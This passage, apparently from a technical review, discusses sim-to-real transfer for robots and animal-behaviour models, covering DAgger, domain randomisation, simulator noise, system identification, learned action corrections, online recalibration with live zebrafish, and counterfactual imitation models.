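4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can take over part of the time in early rounds, because a poor policy reaches many states that a better one will never visit.

In the racing game that Bagnell describes, each round of DAgger added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. The car almost never left the track after five rounds, and never after fifteen.

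Ross and colleagues also used DAgger to play *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings didn't show what to do right next to one, and a controller that copied them often got stuck there. DAgger's early controllers got stuck too, but this added the missing situations to the data, and later controllers learned to get free.

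DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions, which rules out live animals. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a variant, *Data as Demonstrator*, that uses the recording to correct a model that predicts several steps ahead. Suppose the simulated fish has drifted to 6 cm from the wall when the recorded fish is at 5 cm, and the recorded fish then moves to 5.2 cm. The new training example trains the model to move from 6 cm to 5.2 cm. This correction makes sense for a system that follows fixed laws. But a live fish acts partly at random, so the simulated fish may be at 6 cm only because it made a different, equally realistic turn. The correction would then teach the model a pull towards the wall that live fish don't have.

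Another option is to add noise to the expert's actions during recording, as Zhang and colleagues do. This takes only one round, but it is essential to store the actions the expert intended. When the researchers trained a simulated running robot on the noisy actions instead, the result was catastrophic. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than this simpler method because its early policies performed so badly that the states they reached were of little use.

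Researchers can disturb a fish's surroundings, although they can't add noise to its tail beats. For instance, they could project a partner that swims off until it is 35 cm away, which would supply some of the missing data on long-range attraction.

### Training in many simulators

Domain randomisation trains a controller in many versions of a simulator, so that it can't rely on the details of one. Before each trial, the program draws new values for properties such as friction, delay or lighting. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) writes the objective as an average:

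maximise over θ: E[J(π_θ; ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

Here ξ stands for the simulator's parameters, and p is the distribution that the engineers choose for them. The controller π_θ has adjustable weights θ, and J is its expected total reward in the simulator with parameters ξ. E is the average over simulators.

The choice of p matters a lot. In the lamp example, controllers A and B correct 100% and 30% of the measured error at each step. A does better when measurements are instant, but B does better when they arrive one step late. The table shows each controller's total error over six steps, averaged over simulators with and without the delay.

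| Share of simulators with the delay | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0° | 20.6° |
| 50% | 20.0° | 22.2° |
| 60% | 24.0° | 22.5° |
| 100% | 40.0° | 23.7° |

An optimiser would still choose A if half of the simulators had the delay, and would switch to B only if more than about 56% of them did. If the real robot has no delay, B would perform worse than A.

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) also describes methods that train for the worst simulated cases instead of the average. If we judge each controller by its worst case, B wins when even one simulator has the delay. He and Xu consider this caution worthwhile when the real conditions are unknown and failure is expensive.

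### Too little noise and too much

Adding noise to simulated sensors and motors was an early form of randomisation. Jakobi and colleagues tested how much noise a simulator needs, using a two-wheeled robot called the Khepera. They evolved neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. They ran the simulator with no noise, with the level they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that level.

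They ran the evolution five times for each task and noise level and loaded the 30 resulting networks onto the robot. They scored each network out of 10 on how well it behaved in simulation and how closely its behaviour on the robot matched. The table shows the average scores.

| Simulated noise | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
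| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured amount of noise gave the best average marks on every criterion. But the researchers assigned the marks subjectively, and each average covers only five networks, whose individual marks overlap between noise levels. The ways particular networks failed are more convincing evidence.

One network, evolved without noise, circled the simulated arena by turning exactly 90° each time. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it left this route and hit objects on the side where the network could not detect them.

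Another network, which relied on the doubled noise, used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received too little light to drive the wheels. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally raised both readings at once and moved the robot forward. The real robot jittered on the spot and sometimes backed away from the lamp. An optimiser can therefore exploit too much noise in a simulator as well as too little.

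Transfer also depends on the kind of noise in the simulator. Simulators usually give each sensor its own independent error, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that the errors of some sensors rise and fall together, and that controllers transferred better when the simulator included this correlated noise. If a controller averages eight sensors, each with a typical error of 1, the average has a typical error of about 0.35 (1/√8) when the errors are independent, but still 1 when all eight share the same error. A simulator that treated shared errors as independent would therefore make averaging look almost three times as accurate as it is.

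### How wide to make the range

*AffordSim* (2026) reports a test of the same question. Four models were trained on simulated demonstrations of putting a banana on a plate, then tested on a real robot. In the real trials, the banana always lay within a 10 cm window. The table shows success rates for the best model, Pi 0.5.

| Range of positions in training | Demonstrations | Real success |
|---|---|---|
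| No variation | 300 | 10% |
| 10 cm | 300 | 30% |
| 15 cm | 675 | 40% |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 50% |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 40% |

The number of demonstrations grew in proportion to the area, so the central 10 cm should have contained about 300 of them at every width from 10 cm up. Any improvement beyond 10 cm therefore followed the addition of demonstrations from places where the real banana never lay. Each success rate comes from only ten trials, so the final drop is just one more failure. The other three models also improved and levelled off by 20 cm, so the results are better evidence that the improvement has a limit than that success declines at larger widths.

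The most useful properties to randomise depend on the task. In *VLK* (2026), varying the lighting raised a humanoid's walking success rate from 41% to 87%, while varying the camera raised it only to 48%. Varying both raised it to 90%. These tests took place in a simulator that varied the same two properties, so they don't show how much randomisation helped in the real world.

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found almost the reverse for handling objects. Varying camera position and table height helped most, including on real robots, while varying lighting and background alone helped little. This is plausible, since a robot has to judge an object's position accurately to reach for it. Varying everything together worked best there too.

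Focusing the variation on known failures can be more efficient than spreading it widely. *Fail2Progress* (2025) generates simulated training data that resemble the situations in which a robot has failed. This method succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 48% for randomised objects and surroundings. Its advantage grew with the number of objects. The success rates were 90% and 59% with three objects, and 82% and 36% with seven. The robot has to fail first, which may be expensive.

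*Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) notes that randomisation covers only the parameters that someone has chosen to vary. If the motors respond instantly in every version of the simulator, varying the friction won't prepare a controller for slow ones. He and Xu cite a four-legged robot for which randomising the physics was not enough. Tan and colleagues had to improve the simulated motors first, then randomise only what remained uncertain.

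### Correcting the simulator

System identification means measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator's parameters until the two behave alike. In the Khepera experiment, Jakobi and colleagues tuned three constants in the simulated motor controller to match the real robot's movements. The best values were 3,800, 800 and 100, exactly those in the robot's own software, which provides an unusually clear check on the method.

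But this method can only adjust parameters that the simulator already has. If a formula assumes that motors respond instantly, no setting of its constants will produce a delay. Hwangbo and colleagues (as described by He and Xu) replaced the motor formula in a simulator with a network trained on data from the real motors. Policies trained in this simulator then worked on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, without further training, and could get it back up after a fall.

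A network can also correct the simulator as a whole. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, did this for a humanoid robot that imitates athletes' movements, such as a basketball player's jump shot. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a policy in simulation to follow the movements.
2. Run it on the real robot, recording its actions and the positions it reaches.
3. Replay those actions in the simulator, and train a second network to adjust them so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did.
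4. Build this correction into the simulator and continue training the policy there.
5. Remove the correction and load the policy onto the robot.

The corrected simulator is

s(t + 1) = f_sim(s(t), a(t) + Δ(s(t), a(t)))

where s is the robot's state, a is the policy's action, f_sim is the original simulator and Δ is the learned correction. Suppose the real motors deliver only 80% of the force that the policy commands. The correction is then −0.2a, and the policy learns to command 25% more force, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The correction has to come out before the policy runs on the robot, because the real motors already weaken each command.

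Gao and colleagues report lower errors from correcting actions than from system identification, domain randomisation or a network that corrects the simulator's predicted states. This held both for transfer between simulators and on the real robot. They criticise randomisation for making controllers too cautious for agile movements, though they still used some of it in step 1.

The method needs a first policy good enough to run on the robot, and a motion-capture system to record the robot's motion. The correction depends on which movements were recorded, so one learned from jumps may be wrong for crawling. Because the correction changes only the actions, it can't reproduce effects that the simulated motors couldn't cause, such as the push of a strong gust of wind.

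Engineers can also train on real and simulated data together. Maddukuri and colleagues did this for a robot arm and a humanoid. *Physical AI: A Survey* reports that the average success rate on six real tasks rose from 45% to 83%. *Physical AI: Concepts* reports that the benefit remained even with 400 real demonstrations.

A simulator doesn't have to be equally accurate everywhere. Aljalbout and colleagues cite results in which a model that was accurate mainly in high-reward situations led to better control than a uniformly accurate one.

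### Building in structure

Another way to prevent a wrong rule is to make the model unable to represent it. If a fish model receives its distance to the wall but not its position in the tank, it can't learn to turn 20 cm from the centre. The same approach made the pen-placing robot arm less sensitive to table height. However, such a model also can't represent a fish that returns to a particular spot in open water, which some animals may do.

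Symmetry can make the available data go further. If fish treat left and right alike, the turn f in response to a neighbour should satisfy

f(d, −θ, −φ) = −f(d, θ, φ)

where d is the neighbour's distance, θ its direction and φ its relative heading. A fish that turns 10° to the right for a neighbour on its right should then turn 10° to the left in the mirror-image situation, so each recorded turn provides two training examples. But if live fish turned 10° towards neighbours on the right and only 6° towards those on the left, the model would predict 8° for both. A lamp on one side of the tank could cause a difference like this.

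Measuring a model's parts separately prevents errors that cancel in one condition but not in another. Tetras' distance from the wall depends on the length of their kicks and how strongly they turn away. A model fitted only to that distance could make the kicks too long and the turns too strong, and still match. In a larger tank, the two errors might no longer cancel. Measuring the kicks directly avoids this. Similarly, measuring the robotic fish's tail before its swimming runs left only the water forces to fit.

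Aljalbout and colleagues describe a similar division in robots, where one module handles vision and another chooses actions. If only the room's appearance changes, engineers may need to retrain only the vision module.

Built-in structure does harm when the assumption behind it is false. Action chunking, for example, assumes that the system stays stable between observations. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking greatly improved a simulated robot arm's success at hanging up a tool, a task in which a low-level controller keeps the arm stable. Chunking was disastrous on the running robot, which has no such controller.

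A movement formula can be too rigid in the same way. Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics*, present AnimaRL, a system that first fits a simple equation to an animal's recorded movement:

v_next = (1 − d) · v + u · a · Δt

Here v is velocity, a is the direction in which the animal pushes, and Δt is the time step. The system estimates the damping d and the strength of each push u from recordings. The typical error in the next velocity was 0.008 to 0.022 for newts and 0.009 for a silkmoth, but 0.056 to 0.105 for flies. (The units depend on the size of the arena, so the comparison between species is rough.)

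Flies spend much of their time at rest and sometimes move very fast, so one pair of values can't describe both well. Fujii and colleagues suggest letting the model switch between several modes of movement.

### Adjusting on site

Retraining can sometimes adapt a controller to a new condition. Retraining the tetra network on new live pairs, for example, made its simulated fish behave more like live ones, though nobody tested the retrained network on the robot. Retraining needs recordings from the new condition, so it can't help predict behaviour in a tank that hasn't been built yet.

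Some robots adjust to new conditions without retraining. He and Xu describe a method called rapid motor adaptation, in which one network estimates the properties of the surroundings from the robot's recent movements and passes the estimate to the policy. A four-legged robot using this method adapted within a fraction of a second. The method works only for changes that affect the robot's recent movements and resemble those in training.

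In *How to Blend a Robot within a Group of Zebrafish*, Cazenille, Chemtob and colleagues (2018) kept recalibrating a robot's model while it interacted with four live zebrafish in two rooms joined by a corridor. They ran ten 30-minute trials, each with new fish. A model fitted beforehand to average data would have missed the differences between groups and any changes during a trial.

One of three 32-core computers tracked the fish and controlled the robot. Every 60 seconds, the second measured how the fish had behaved over the previous 120 seconds. The third then searched for parameters that made simulated fish behave similarly, and sent the best ones to the robot. It used an evolutionary search with 60 candidates and about 15 generations per minute, and started each search with the candidates left from the last.

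The similarity score combines the distances between individuals, the distance to the wall, the time in each zone and the movements between zones:

S = (I₁ · I₂ · I₃ · I₄)^(1/4)

Each similarity I is 1 minus a Hellinger distance, so S is 1 for a perfect match. The average S rose from about 0.61 to 0.83 within five minutes, then stayed near 0.85. Cazenille and colleagues use the square-root version of the Hellinger distance, while the tetra studies use a different scale. If all four similarities were equal, the rise from 0.61 to 0.85 would correspond to a drop in distance from about 0.15 to 0.02 on the tetra studies' scale.

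The score is weaker evidence about the robot than it appears, because its description is inconsistent. According to the text, it compares the robot with the fish, but according to the results caption, it compares the fish with the best calibrated models. If the caption is right, the search had selected those models for a high score, and a simulated fish can score well even if the robot can't reproduce its movements. The researchers also report no trials with a model calibrated only once, so the experiment doesn't show how much continuous recalibration helped.

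Recalibration could also preserve a problem the robot causes. If the robot frightens the fish into staying near the wall, the program will fit that behaviour and make the robot stay near the wall too. Recordings of the same fish without the robot would help detect this.

The method adjusts the model's parameters but not its form. Cazenille and colleagues had divided the arena into zones by hand and specified how fish behave in each, so a differently shaped arena would need a new design. The program also drew the robot's speed from earlier measurements instead of optimising it.

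### Telling a model which condition it is in

If one model has to cover several known conditions, researchers can give it the condition as an input. Fujii and colleagues tried this with AnimaRL. After fitting the movement equation, the system learns a policy from the recordings, then improves it in simulation, with rewards for reaching a target and for staying close to a recorded path. The recordings show male flies and newts pursuing females, and a male silkmoth walking towards the source of an odour.

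This training didn't help equally with every species. An earlier method reproduced the duration of the flies' pursuits better, while AnimaRL's basic version, DQDIL, did better with the newts. For the silkmoth, the differences were too uncertain to rank the methods.

The counterfactual version, DQCIL, is meant to predict what an animal would have done under another condition. One part of the network predicts the condition from the network's internal summary of the situation, and training changes the summary to make this harder. This is intended to separate the effect of the condition from the effect of differences in the situations that arose under it.

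The researchers recorded silkmoth walks in virtual reality, half with odour, wind and visual cues and half with odour alone. The table gives 95% intervals for how much longer the paths were with odour alone, in the paper's normalised units.

| | Increase in path length |
|---|---|
| Live silkmoth | 1.34 to 2.22 |
| DQCIL (counterfactual version) | 0.05 to 1.06 |
| DQDIL (basic version) | −0.01 to 0.67 |

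The counterfactual version reproduced the direction of the response but, judging by the midpoints of the intervals, only about a third of its size. The basic version didn't reliably reproduce the direction. However, its interval only just includes zero and overlaps heavily with the counterfactual version's, so this isn't strong evidence that the counterfactual version is better.

Fujii and colleagues then gave each model the opposite cue, for example indicating that wind and vision were present in a trial without them. Only the switch from reduced to full cues in the counterfactual version had a clear effect. Switching from full to reduced cues did not reliably change the path length.

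Even the successful switch is hard to interpret. The paper says that the path became longer, as expected, but live silkmoths took shorter paths with full cues. The reported change is positive, from 0.02 to 1.10. In a similar test with artificial chasers, the paper describes a negative change as a longer path, so a positive change should mean a shorter one, as in the live animals. Either the paper's description is reversed or the model's path length changed in the wrong direction.

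The artificial chasers also responded to only one switch, from individual to shared rewards. Their paths became longer, as the researchers had expected, but the recordings showed no reliable difference between the two conditions.

In both tests, the training data included both conditions. Switching the cue therefore tests whether the model can apply a known condition to another situation, which is easier than predicting a new condition. A cue with two values also can't describe a silkmoth that has wind but no vision. Researchers would need separate inputs for wind and vision, and recordings in which the two vary independently.
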